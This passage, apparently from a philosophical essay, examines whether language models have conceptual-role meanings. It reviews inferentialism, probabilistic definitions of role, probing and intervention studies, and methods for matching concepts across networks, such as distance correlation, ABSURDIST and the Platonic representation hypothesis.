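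Arai and Tsugawa find a source of norms in the later stage of training, when people compare a model's answers and the training program adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. They compare negative feedback to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its rules. This feedback does make some outputs count as mistakes, although the answer people prefer doesn't always follow from what came before. They also acknowledge that Brandom's inferences connect whole propositions, while models compute with continuous vectors. A model trained only on text fits a stricter form of inferentialism than Brandom's own, one that leaves out perception.

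Arai and Tsugawa's most relevant claim is that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" through identical mechanisms, and so has no way to tell a truth of meaning from a truth about the world. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In other text, people correct anyone who mentions a married bachelor but accept descriptions of cats that never purr. A model has to respond differently to these two kinds of exception to predict such text well, though Arai and Tsugawa don't test whether models do.

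They then use this claim against Fodor and Lepore's objection about brown cows, which they think relies on the analytic-synthetic distinction that Quine undermined. But Fodor and Lepore's dilemma depends on Quine being right. If models make no such distinction, the dilemma applies to the models' conceptual roles too.

### A graph of links

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) finds it "simply odd" to deny that models have inferential semantics (meaning that comes from relations between expressions). He notes that models match or exceed people at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and at recognising synonyms and more general terms. He rejects the objection that they have memorised the answers, because most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text and so need some other way to predict the rest.

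His test for inferential semantics is whether a model has acquired a world model, which he describes as a graph of links between concepts. To infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, for instance, a system needs the link from "car" to "vehicle". The graph has to cover a good share of everyday concepts. A handful of links isn't enough, just as two pairs of words don't make an English-German dictionary. People also have to be able to interpret some of the links.

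This is easier to satisfy than Block's requirement. Søgaard says that WordNet, a database of relations between words, can be a world model. But Block's roles consist of what representations cause, and a database doesn't infer anything until someone runs a program on it. A graph with very broad coverage can also fail to separate "cat" from "dog" if it contains only categories and leaves out purring, barking and the like.

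### The rules for "and"

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reply directly to Piantadosi and Hill. They argue mainly that an expression has meaning only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models lack these. Conceptual role semantics would avoid this argument if the right role were enough for meaning.

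Hattiangadi and Schoubye take "and" as their example, which is the theory's most favourable case. They grant that the rules for inferring to and from "p and q" fix the meaning of "and", and that a model's inputs and outputs follow these rules. But the rules are templates with blanks, and a system can fit them without having anything to do with language. An AND-gate, an electronic part whose output is on exactly when both of its inputs are on, fits the same templates with voltages in the blanks. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "and" expresses conjunction only if what fills the blanks can be true or false, and they have already argued that a model's outputs can't be.

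Block's problem is that two words in one vocabulary, "cat" and "dog", have the same role if only analytic truths count. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's problem, which doesn't depend on the shortage of analytic truths, is that one pattern of roles can occur both in a language and in an electrical panel. The word "and" avoids Block's problem but not theirs. Adding weak regularities helps with Block's problem because it makes the roles of "cat" and "dog" differ. It would also rule out most electrical panels, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that a richer pattern needs content just as a simple one does.

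Piantadosi and Hill's paper suggests a reply, which is that a symbol means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with other symbols, such as those for true and false, within a broader system. The two rules would then be only part of the role of "and". The roles Block describes also include effects on what a thinker wonders about and decides to do, and an AND-gate has no such effects. It is disputed whether a language model has them, but it clearly has more of the surrounding structure than the gate does.

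The remaining claim is that nothing in a model has content. One argument for it is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the vector a transformer starts with. Later layers change that vector to fit the context, as they did with the bark of a dog and the bark of a birch.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give another, more interesting argument, though they direct it at a different opponent. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have exactly the same connections as a model trained on English. This is like a role-preserving swap for a whole language. But someone who believes in narrow content can accept this result, because the two models, like Maya and her twin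 on Twin Earth, would differ only in what their words refer to.

Their conclusion is also about a model's outputs, not its internal states. Block distinguishes inherited meaning, which words on a page have only because someone can read them, from autonomous meaning, which representations in a brain would have without a reader. A sentence printed by a language model could have only inherited meaning even if the internal states that produced it had conceptual roles.

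### Probable texts and probable truths

Language models produce probabilities, so Field's definition from 1977 seems a natural way to make their conceptual roles precise. In symbols, sentences A and B have the same role for a person if, for every further sentence C,

P(A | C) = P(B | C),

where P(A | C) is how strongly she believes A on the supposition that C is true.

This condition is demanding, because two sentences share a role only if she is certain of each given the other. If we let C be B, the right-hand side is 1, so she must be certain of A given B. If we let C be A, she must be certain of B given A. "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is an animal" don't share a role, because if Felix is an animal, he might be a dog.

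Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, similarly define the meaning of a prompt as the scores a model gives to every possible continuation of it. Two prompts have the same meaning for the model if each continuation gets the same score after one as after the other.

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score of a continuation is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the score is the cube root of their product, or about 0.43. Because nobody can check every continuation, Liu and colleagues sample some from each prompt and average the differences between the logarithms of the scores. They found that 10 to 20 samples per prompt were enough.

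Field compares the probabilities of A and B given other sentences, while Liu and colleagues compare the probabilities of other texts given A and B. This difference wouldn't matter if both were using degrees of belief. If P(C | A) = P(C | B) for every C, then, as before, letting C be A shows that A is certain given B, and letting C be B shows that B is certain given A.

However, a degree of belief measures how confident someone is that a sentence is true, while a language model's probability measures how likely a text is to come next. The two can come apart in several ways:

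- After "Felix is", the continuations "a cat" and "an animal" compete, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Someone can be certain that Felix is both.
- Few writers would follow "Felix is a cat" with "Felix is an animal", because it is too obvious to mention. The second sentence is an unlikely text but a certain truth.
- "Once upon a time" makes a sentence about a talking cat more likely, though neither the writer nor the reader believes it.
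- "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is a kitty" have the same role for Maya on Field's definition. But people say "kitty" more often to children, so the two sentences tend to have different continuations.

The difference also affects an entailment test that Liu and colleagues propose. To test whether "Felix is a cat" implies "Felix is an animal", they take the lower of the two sentences' scores for each continuation. If these lower scores are closer to the scores for "Felix is an animal" than to those for "Felix is a cat", they conclude that it does. This would make sense if continuations were consequences, since everything that follows from Felix's being an animal also follows from his being a cat.

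Here are some invented scores:

| Continuation | After "Felix is a cat" | After "Felix is an animal" | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He needs food." | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "He purrs." | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "He barks." | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With only the first two rows, the scores for "animal" are the lower ones, so the test gives the right answer. With the third row, the average difference in logarithms is 0.77 for "animal" and 0.54 for "cat", so by this test being an animal implies being a cat. The test goes wrong here because "He barks" can easily come after "Felix is an animal" but doesn't follow from it.

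Liu and colleagues report that their method largely agrees with people's judgements, so real continuations probably cause fewer problems than these. But the test always gives an implication in one direction or the other. Given "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is a dog", its result would be that one implies the other.

We can get closer to measuring a degree of belief by asking the model "Is Felix an animal?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", because those two answers compete as a sentence and its denial do. The result still depends on the rest of the prompt. Millière and Buckner point out that a model told to answer as a conspiracy theorist might say that birds are robots. So the model may not have a single set of beliefs to measure.

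A model could still have internal states that work like beliefs. Millière and Buckner call it a "redescription fallacy" to argue that because training rewarded a model for predicting text, predicting text is all it does. We have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether any of them work like beliefs.

### Is "animal" special?

If models have something like analytic links, they should treat "cats are animals" differently from "cats purr". There is some evidence that they represent categories in a distinctive way. According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Park and colleagues found that a model's last step, which turns an internal vector into scores for the next token, encodes hierarchies of concepts geometrically. Their method covers only single-token concepts, so the 2026 paper develops one that also covers longer names, such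 as Babe Ruth in the category of baseball players.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains this geometry by how often words appear near one another. In Word2vec vectors for words from parts of WordNet's hierarchy, the directions of greatest variation separated broad categories, and directions of less variation separated narrower ones. Large language models showed the same pattern. This broad-to-narrow order resembles the order in which Saxe and colleagues' networks learned their categories.

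The paper agrees with Park and colleagues that the hierarchy is real, but argues that it doesn't require directions at exact right angles. Right angles would be convenient because a network could then change which animal a pattern stands for without changing whether it stands for an animal. The modes in the earlier table of cats, dogs, oaks and roses happened to have this property.

So being an animal and purring have different places in the geometry, but only because being an animal is broader. Many things in the texts are animals, and few of them purr. A contingent fact about all animals would look just as broad as a definition. For example, nearly every animal that people write about lives on Earth, but "lives on Earth" isn't part of the meaning of "cat". The broad division between animals and plants also doesn't distinguish cats from dogs.

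A better test would look at how a model handles exceptions. Suppose we tell it that a "blenk" is a kind of cat, and ask whether blenks are animals and whether they purr. Because the word is made up, the model would have to answer from what it has learned about cats. Then we mention one blenk that can't purr and another that turns out not to be an animal. If the model still calls the first one a cat but not the second, it treats the link between being a cat and being an animal differently from the link between being a cat and purring.

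We would have to repeat the test with many different wordings because, as Millière and Buckner note, models' successes are often brittle, and superficial changes to a task can make their performance collapse. Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that "cats are animals" is analytic for the model. Quine would say that the belief is just more central and so harder to give up. If the model kept calling the second blenk a cat, its answer would match Putnam's about the robots from Mars.

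### Reading states and changing them

The geometry of a model's states can show that they carry information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner explain the difference with an example from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to continue with "are", not "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

To see whether the model's state carries the information that the subject is plural, researchers train a probe, a simple program that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the activity inside the model. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is there, but it might not affect the model's choice of verb. To find out, researchers erase the information about number and leave the rest of the state as intact as they can. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, their model became worse at matching verbs to subjects.

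An intervention can also help explain a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies its internal state as "plural". Researchers can shift the state towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes. If it does, that is some evidence that the model made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural.

Because Block's roles are causal, only interventions can test directly whether a state has one. The findings about hierarchies and Xu and colleagues' earlier result about sorting objects into categories come from reading states without intervening on them. They show that the information that cats are animals is available in the model, which is necessary but not sufficient for a conceptual role.

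In a similar experiment on "cat", researchers could remove whatever separates animals from plants in the model's state, then ask the model whether cats breathe, eat and have parents. If those answers got worse while its answers about purring and whiskers stayed the same, the model would be relying on "cats are animals" to draw further conclusions. If nothing changed, the model might have stored "cats breathe" as a separate fact, or the researchers might have missed another copy of the information they tried to remove.

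Interventions also reveal effects that don't belong to a conceptual role. In a nursery rhyme, the state for "cat" may make "hat" more likely because the words rhyme. Block's conceptual roles exclude this effect because it isn't an inference. We can often distinguish inferences from other associations in people by asking what they believe, but in a language model, both show up as a change in the probability of the next token. Researchers therefore have to vary the question and the style of the text to tell them apart.

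## Can the same concept be found in two different networks?

Suppose researchers have found the vector that one language model uses for cats and want to find its counterpart in a second model. They can't compare the two models' vectors number by number. One model may use 300 numbers for each word and the other several thousand. Even if both use 300, each model's training starts from different random connection strengths, so the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth number in the other.

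Researchers could instead compare how the patterns within each model relate to one another. If "cat" is close to "kitten" and far from "teapot" in both models, that is some reason to think the models share a concept. When networks were still tiny, philosophers began arguing about whether this could work.

### Concepts as places on a map

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a network's state gets its content from its position in the space of all the network's possible states. Each unit is one axis, so a pattern of activity over three units is a point in a three-dimensional space. As the network learns, patterns for similar things move closer together. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) compares such a space to a map of similarities and differences, on which concepts are dense regions.

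One of Churchland's illustrations is a space for faces, with axes for features such as the width of the nose. Faces that lie close together in this space should look alike. He guessed that the space people actually use has at least twenty axes.

If concepts are positions, Maya and Tom have similar concepts of cats when the two concepts have similar positions. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object that positions can be compared only within a single space. They imagine two people who each have a concept of Nebraska. One believes it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara. The other has never heard of Guadalajara, so her space has no axis for being near it. Churchland's proposal doesn't determine how similar their concepts of Nebraska are, because a position in one space has no distance from a position in another.

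The proposal also needs a reason for choosing one set of axes over another. If we replaced the axis for nose width with one for the person's weight, distances in the space would no longer match how similar the faces look.

The axes also need meanings of their own. Placing "dog" high on an axis for being an animal is much like counting the inference from "dog" to "animal" as part of the concept. It would then be circular for the axis to get its meaning from its link to "dog". The axis could get its meaning from contact with animals instead, but Fodor and Lepore ask why "dog" couldn't then get its meaning from contact with dogs, which would make the space unnecessary.

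They also doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if we could measure it. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats. Imitation diamonds are very similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond won't be satisfied with an imitation.

The diamond example, like Block's law about goals and actions, gives us a good reason to want one thinker's desires and beliefs to share the same concepts, since they have to fit together. It gives us a weaker reason to want different thinkers to share concepts, because we can explain Maya's actions with her concepts and Tom's with his.

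### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998) argue in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same relative distances to the other points in their own networks. The two spaces don't need the same axes. Two maps of the same cities can have different scales, and one can have south at the top, but distances on one map will still be proportional to distances on the other.

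To compare two networks, Laakso and Cottrell give both the same inputs and record the pattern that each input produces. Within each network, they measure the distance between every pair of patterns. With m inputs, this gives m(m − 1)/2 distances per network, so ten inputs give 45. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or enlarging either network's set of patterns leaves this correlation unchanged. The method also works when the networks have different numbers of units.

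Neuroscientists have a similar method. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to relate brain activity to behaviour and computer models. This is difficult because nobody knows which unit in a model corresponds to which recording from a brain, but tables of distances can be compared without knowing this.

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on small networks that classified 627 measurements of coloured samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. Different networks received the measurements in different codes, which they compare to the senses of different species. One code used decimals, another used binary digits, and a third represented each value as a bump of activity spread over five units. The fourth gave only a sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were sorted by colour.

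| Networks compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same code, different random starts | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and bump codes with one another | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal code with serial numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Laakso and Cottrell think the low figure in the last row is probably due to shorter training. The high figures don't just reflect the inputs. In the second experiment, distances between the hidden patterns correlated at only 0.23 with distances between the decimal inputs.

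However, all the networks learned to give the same five labels. Such a network tends to put two reds closer together than a red and a blue, which alone produces a good deal of correlation. Two networks could share this pattern and still differ in whether red is closer to yellow or to purple. Townsend (2023) extended the method to compare the relations between representations explicitly, across networks with a variety of settings.

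### Do equal distances mean equal content?

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural space, where each axis is the activity of one unit, with semantic space, where each axis is a property such as hardness. A method for matching brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't necessarily match states with the same content.

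They illustrate this with rocks. Suppose Maya places things by hardness, colour and weight. Tom uses the same three axes plus a fourth for how alive things are, and he thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Maya's and Tom's concepts of rocks can have the same position on the three axes they share, but we would hardly say the concepts are the same.

This is a problem for Churchland's idea that we can compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger one. It is less of a problem for comparing distances. If Tom thinks that rocks are alive and bricks aren't, his patterns for rocks and bricks will be further apart than Maya's, so the difference in their concepts shows up in the table of distances.

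Fodor and Lepore are right that inferring equal content from equal distances requires a further argument. In the very small network described earlier, swapping the connections to the output units for breathing and purring left every distance unchanged but made the network predict that all animals purr.

Two networks can also produce the same distances by using different features of their inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing tables of distances can therefore lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. Suppose one network sorts photographs of cats and dogs by the animals' ears, while another sorts them by the background. If all the cats are on sofas and all the dogs are on lawns, the two networks may have nearly the same table of distances. A photograph of a dog on a sofa would reveal the difference, because the first network would group it with the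 dogs and the second with the cats.

Grindrod and colleagues answer the objection about choosing axes by pointing out that the axes in a language model aren't properties like hardness. Even in a simple table of counts, the column for "bark" records how often other words occur near "bark". These counts are facts about the text, so the theorist doesn't have to divide properties into basic ones that serve as axes and others that the space represents.

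The number of dimensions still matters, because two words can be close together in one space and far apart in a space with an extra dimension. Grindrod and colleagues treat the number as a practical choice. A circle needs only two dimensions, and drawing it in three adds nothing. Similarly, researchers can test how many dimensions a model can use before its performance stops improving.

They account for people with different vocabularies by adopting the philosopher Mary Hesse's idea that communication takes place where two people's networks of words overlap. We could then compare two people's concepts of Nebraska by their links to places that both people have heard of. But first we have to know how one person's words correspond to the other's.

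### Which one is the cat?

Laakso and Cottrell's method requires labels. They know which pattern in each network came from which sample, so they know which distances to compare. Without the labels, we couldn't check whether Tom's cat is as close to his dog as Maya's cat is to hers.

Fodor thought that every account of similar concepts either relies on sameness or is circular. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, describe his argument using two people's concepts of George Washington. An account might say that the concepts are similar because the two people share beliefs about him. If those beliefs have exactly the same content, the account relies on sameness. If they are only similar, it explains similar concepts by similar beliefs, which is circular.

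One way to answer Fodor is to match the concepts without using labels. For example, the toy counts for "cat", "dog" and "bird" gave cosine similarities of 0.61 for cat and dog, 0.21 for dog and bird, and 0.06 for cat and bird. Suppose a second network has the same three similarities, but we don't know which of its items is which. There are six ways to match its items with those in the first network. For each way, we can add up the squared differences between the matched similarities.

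| Matching | Total squared difference |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 |
| Cat and dog exchanged | 0.045 |
| Cat and bird exchanged | 0.320 |
| All three wrong (two ways) | 0.485 |
| Dog and bird exchanged | 0.605 |

Exchanging cat and dog leaves 0.61 in the right place but swaps 0.21 and 0.06. The total isn't zero, so we can detect the mistake, but it is by far the smallest total for any mistake because cats and dogs have similar relations to birds. If the two were equally similar to birds, the total would be zero and the exchange would be a role-preserving swap, like exchanging i with −i.

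Two networks that learned from different text won't have exactly the same similarities. We therefore also have to consider approximate role-preserving swaps, which change the relations only slightly. Suppose the second network learned from stories in which cats often chase birds. Its similarity is still 0.61 for cat and dog, but it is 0.16 for cat and bird and 0.12 for dog and bird. The correct matching now gives

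(0.06 − 0.16)² + (0.21 − 0.12)² = 0.0181,

while exchanging cat and dog gives

(0.06 − 0.12)² + (0.21 − 0.16)² = 0.0061.

The wrong matching fits better, so anyone who relied on these similarities alone would take the second network's cats for dogs.

More words can help. For each other word w, let a(w) be its similarity to "cat" minus its similarity to "dog" in the first network, and let b(w) be the same difference in the second. If all the other words are already correctly matched, the correct matching of "cat" and "dog" beats the exchange exactly when

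the sum of a(w) × b(w) over all the other words is greater than 0.

In the example, "bird" is the only other word, and its product is −0.15 × 0.04 = −0.006, so the exchange gives the better match. A word like "purr" would probably add a large positive product, because it should be closer to "cat" in both networks.

Many weak tendencies would also be enough to match concepts between the two networks. Suppose every word's differences are the same size, and for each word there is a 55% chance that the networks agree on whether it is closer to "cat" or to "dog". If the words are independent, we would choose the wrong matching about 16% of the time with 100 words and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. These error rates are the same as for guessing an animal's species from weak features, and they also rise if the words provide overlapping evidence.

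The calculation also assumes that we have matched all the other words correctly. Without labels, we might swap "cat" with "dog", "kitten" with "puppy", and "purr" with "bark" all at once. So we have to compare ways of matching whole vocabularies, and even fifteen words can be matched in about 1.3 trillion ways.

### A search without labels

Goldstone and Rogosky wrote a program called ABSURDIST that looks for the right matching without testing every possibility. They illustrate its use with a person who speaks English and German. She could rate how similar a cat, a dog, a lion, a shark and a tortoise are to one another, and separately do the same for "Katze", "Hund", "Löwe", "Hai" and "Schildkröte". The program would then use the two sets of ratings to try to match "cat" with "Katze".

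The program is a small network with one unit for every possible pair of an item from the first system and an item from the second. Each unit starts with a strength of about 0.5, and the strengths then change in small steps. The pair "cat" and "Katze" gets support from the pair "dog" and "Hund" if the distance from "cat" to "dog" is similar to the distance from "Katze" to "Hund". The amount of support is proportional to

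c × e^(−d),

where c is the current strength of the supporting pair and d is the difference between the two distances. A pair also loses strength when it has strong rivals, such as "cat" and "Hund". Groups of pairs that fit together therefore strengthen each other, and the program doesn't need to know any of the matches at the start.

To test it, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random in a two-dimensional space, made a copy, and added a little noise to the position of each point in the copy. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of number of points and noise level. With 0.3% noise, the program matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three points, 74% with five, and 92% with fifteen.

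Larger systems are easier to match, even though there are more ways to get them wrong, because each new point adds a distance to every other point, which makes it harder for a wrong matching to fit. With 0.6% noise, the program matched all fifteen points in 17% of trials, while guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion trials. The program usually found either all of the matches or none.

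This supports a claim by Lenat and Feigenbaum, who worked on a huge database of common-sense knowledge. They thought that if someone replaced all its terms with codes like G001, people could work out what the codes stood for from their knowledge of the world, and that this would get easier as the database grew.

But the test was easy in other ways. The second system was a copy of the first, so a correct matching always existed. The noise was also very small. If the percentages refer to the width of the space, 0.3% moves a point about 3 units in a space 1,000 units wide. Random points also lack the parallel groups found in real vocabularies, where cats have kittens and purr while dogs have puppies and bark, so there are fewer chances to mistake one whole group for another.

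Goldstone and Rogosky allow that two people's concepts can correspond without having the same content. If John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan thinks they grow from spores, their concepts of mushrooms differ but still correspond, because each plays the equivalent role in its own system. Correspondence requires more than similarity. John's concept of alligators may be similar to Joan's concept of crocodiles, but the two don't correspond if his concept of crocodiles matches hers better.

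This seems a good answer to Fodor's charge of circularity, because the program never assumes that two people share a belief. But whether two concepts correspond depends on what other concepts each person has. If John had never heard of crocodiles, his concept of alligators might become the best match for Joan's concept of crocodiles, even though his view of alligators was the same.

The program also doesn't connect either system to the world. Goldstone and Rogosky found that relations inside a system and information from outside work better together than either does alone. For cats and dogs, knowing which pattern in each network goes with the sound of purring could rule out most of the problematic exchanges.

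### Do larger models become more alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality. Models' internal representations should converge as the models improve, even if one learns from pictures and another from words. Huh and colleagues supported this with evidence that more capable models have more similar representations. Xu and colleagues likewise found that language models that were better at naming objects from descriptions had more similar tables of distances between the objects.

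However, two models can have a high overall correlation even if they disagree completely about which pattern is the cat. The database that Xu and colleagues used has 1,854 objects, which make 1,717,731 pairs. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" in one model affects only the 3,704 pairs that contain exactly one of them, about 0.2% of the total, so the correlation would stay almost the same.

*Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) notes that earlier evidence for convergence came from groups of inputs. It proposes a measure for single inputs, based on how much different vision models agree about each one. By choosing inputs with this measure, researchers could raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. A similar measure for single concepts could show whether models agree on "cat" and "dog".

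The overall scores may also be misleading. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues compared each score with the score for randomly paired inputs, as if matching one model's pattern for "cat" with another's for "teapot". If random pairs also get a high score, the score isn't evidence of agreement. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that using larger models or combining results from many layers can inflate the scores. After they corrected for this, the tendency for larger models to be more alike mostly disappeared from measures that compare whole spaces.

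The tendency remained in measures that compare nearest neighbours. Researchers list the few items closest to each item in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If the three nearest neighbours of "cat" are "kitten", "dog" and "tiger" in one model and "dog", "kitten" and "rabbit" in another, the lists share two of their three items. Gröger and colleagues found that as models get larger, their lists of neighbours become more similar, but the distances between those neighbours do not.

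This is a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's proposal that concepts are the same when their distances are the same. Shared neighbours are a weaker kind of agreement, and they may not be enough to tell "cat" from "dog". Suppose the two words are on each other's lists of neighbours and otherwise have the same neighbours, such as "pet", "vet" and "rabbit". If every other word has either both or neither on its list, swapping the two words leaves all the lists in agreement. The lists would then show that both models have the same group of household animals, but not which animal is which.

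Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical about agreement between image and text models. In a small set of pictures, a cat picture's nearest neighbour may be the only other cat. As they added more data, they had to count more neighbours to keep the agreement from collapsing. They also found that the gains from stronger language models level off in recent models. They conclude that image and text models share coarse structure, but that neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions produce agreement on fine detail.

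A coarse structure could group cats and dogs with the other animals without separating the two. The difference between them may be large enough to count as coarse, but an overall result can't show whether it is. A more useful test would be to match image and text models without labels and count how often the matching swaps cats and dogs.

There is also no settled way to measure whether two systems are alike. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as "hopelessly replete with competing methods". *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests describing what two models share by the set of criteria for agreement they meet, rather than looking for a single answer. It arranges these criteria into an ordered structure. For example, two models might share a concept of cats by a criterion based on neighbours but not by one based on distances. This is a sensible way to report the measurements,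 but it leaves open which criterion matters for having the same concept.

### The same text or the same world?

Large language models learn from overlapping collections of text. Two of them may therefore have similar patterns for "cat" because they trained on many of the same sentences, not because they both learned something about cats. Agreement between language models alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

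Agreement between image and text models is harder to explain by shared sentences, but some of the coarse structure these models share could come from people's habits in choosing what to photograph and what to write about. People often photograph and write about cats on sofas, for example.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train two models on texts that don't overlap and come from very different sources, such as novels and veterinary manuals, and then match the models' words without labels. If "cat" still matched "cat", copying the same sentences couldn't explain it. The two sources would still share a language and much of a culture, so researchers might repeat the test with languages that have had little contact.

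It isn't obvious that a common source should count against sharing a concept. Maya and Tom also learned much of what they know about cats from the same kinds of books and conversations, and we don't usually take this as a reason to deny that they share a concept. A common source matters more if we want to use agreement as evidence of accuracy, because two networks trained on Musil's imaginary text about flying cats would agree closely even though cats don't fly.

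### Learning more words

The same methods can compare a network with a later version of itself. This is relevant to holism's difficulty with change over time, for example in saying whether Maya still has the concept of cats she had at six.

Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, a change in the position of a word's vector, from differential instability, a change in its distances from other words' vectors. Rotating all of a model's vectors together produces only absolute instability. The researchers argue that only differential instability could interfere with communication, because a model represents a word's meaning through the word's relations to other words.

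To measure it, they built models before and after adding text. They began with Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but an unusually small vocabulary, and counted the ten words on either side of each word. They then added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words. For a larger test, they trained Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then trained it again with about 21 million words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy added.

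| Word | Uses before | Uses added | Effect on nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| "know" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 1,405 | 3 | The nine nearest stay in the same order |
| "glass" (Stein, then Hemingway) | 2 | 5 | All of the nine nearest are new |
| "atomism" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | 9 | 662 | Three of the ten nearest are new |
| "can" (Wikipedia, then philosophy) | Very many | Very many | The last two of the ten change places |

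Hemingway's story takes place in a café, so the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Glass" is rare in Stein's novel, so a few sentences about drinking were enough to change its position relative to other words. "Know" was already well established, so three more uses barely affected it.

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They also expect rare words to become more stable as a model gets more text, because the common words around them stabilize. If they are right, "cat" should be very stable in a model trained on a lot of text. A child who has heard the word only a few times might be more like the model with two uses of "glass".

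Their results depend on comparing lists of neighbours, not exact distances. The similarity between "know" and "understand" rose from 0.9523 to 0.9528 when they added Hemingway. They describe the meaning of "know" as nearly identical because its neighbours stayed the same. But a change in similarity is a change in relative distance, which they call differential instability, so by their own definition "know" did change slightly.

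A stable list of neighbours doesn't guarantee a stable concept either. The nearest neighbour of "atomism" was "hermeneutics", the theory of interpretation, both before and after the philosophy articles. The two words are both philosophical terms, but they mean very different things. A list like this may show that a word still belongs to philosophy, but not that its meaning is unchanged. Similarly, the neighbours of "cat" could remain words about pets while its meaning changed.

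Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that randomness in Word2vec's training is another complication. Some of the changes they observed in the larger model may have come from retraining, not from the added articles.

Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed to different degrees, with no threshold at which differences in understanding make it fail. In their example, someone says he likes peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which he doesn't like. He and the cook had always understood "peas" slightly differently, but neither noticed until it mattered. Alternatively, they suggest that we could learn how much difference people tolerate by observing when they complain of a misunderstanding.

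Degrees of similarity work well for describing small changes, but they don't determine when a concept has become a different one. Grindrod and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Hamilton and colleagues, who trained separate models on texts from different periods and rotated the models' spaces to line them up as closely as possible. They checked the method on words with known histories, such as "awful", which once meant something like "awe-inspiring" and now means "terrible". Speakers in each generation could probably understand their parents' use of the word, so perhaps no change from one generation to the next was large enough to count as a new concept replacing the old one.

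## Does a network contain separate concepts, or do the units depend on the method used to find them?

Matching concepts between networks requires separate items in each network, such as one pattern for "cat". But a transformer processing a story about a cat computes a new vector for the word each time it occurs and revises that vector at every layer. If the word occurs 50 times and the model has 30 layers, that makes 1,500 vectors, and it isn't obvious that any of them is the model's concept of a cat.

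The easiest candidate to find is tied to the word "cat" rather than the concept. It is the vector the model starts with whenever it reads that word, before the context changes it. The model starts with this vector even in "cat burglar", which refers to a person, but doesn't use it for "the animal that purred on her lap", which describes a cat without the word.

Averaging the later vectors over many sentences about cats would smooth out the differences between contexts. But the model never computes this average, so it can't cause the model's answers. An average can also fall where no real occurrence of the word does, as the average for "bark" might if half the sentences were about trees and half about dogs.

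The concept could instead be a direction in the model's space, so that a state is about cats to the extent that it points that way. Or it could be a region, as on Churchland's map, so that any pattern inside the region counts as a thought about cats. Finally, the model might have the concept if the whole system is disposed to respond to cats in the right ways, even if no part of the network is the concept. Such a disposition isn't enough for Block, because he assigns conceptual roles to internal states that affect one another.

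### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky used the example of coffee to show how much a network's pattern for a concept can depend on context. Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the pattern for coffee is likely to differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee".

Suppose a network has units for properties such as being hot, liquid, brown, grainy, and in contact with china or glass. If we subtract its pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee, the remainder represents a hot brown liquid touching china. If we subtract its pattern for an empty jar from its pattern for a jar of ground coffee, the remainder represents brown grains touching glass. Each remainder represents coffee in a particular setting. Both include "brown", but that property also applies to other things, such as bricks.

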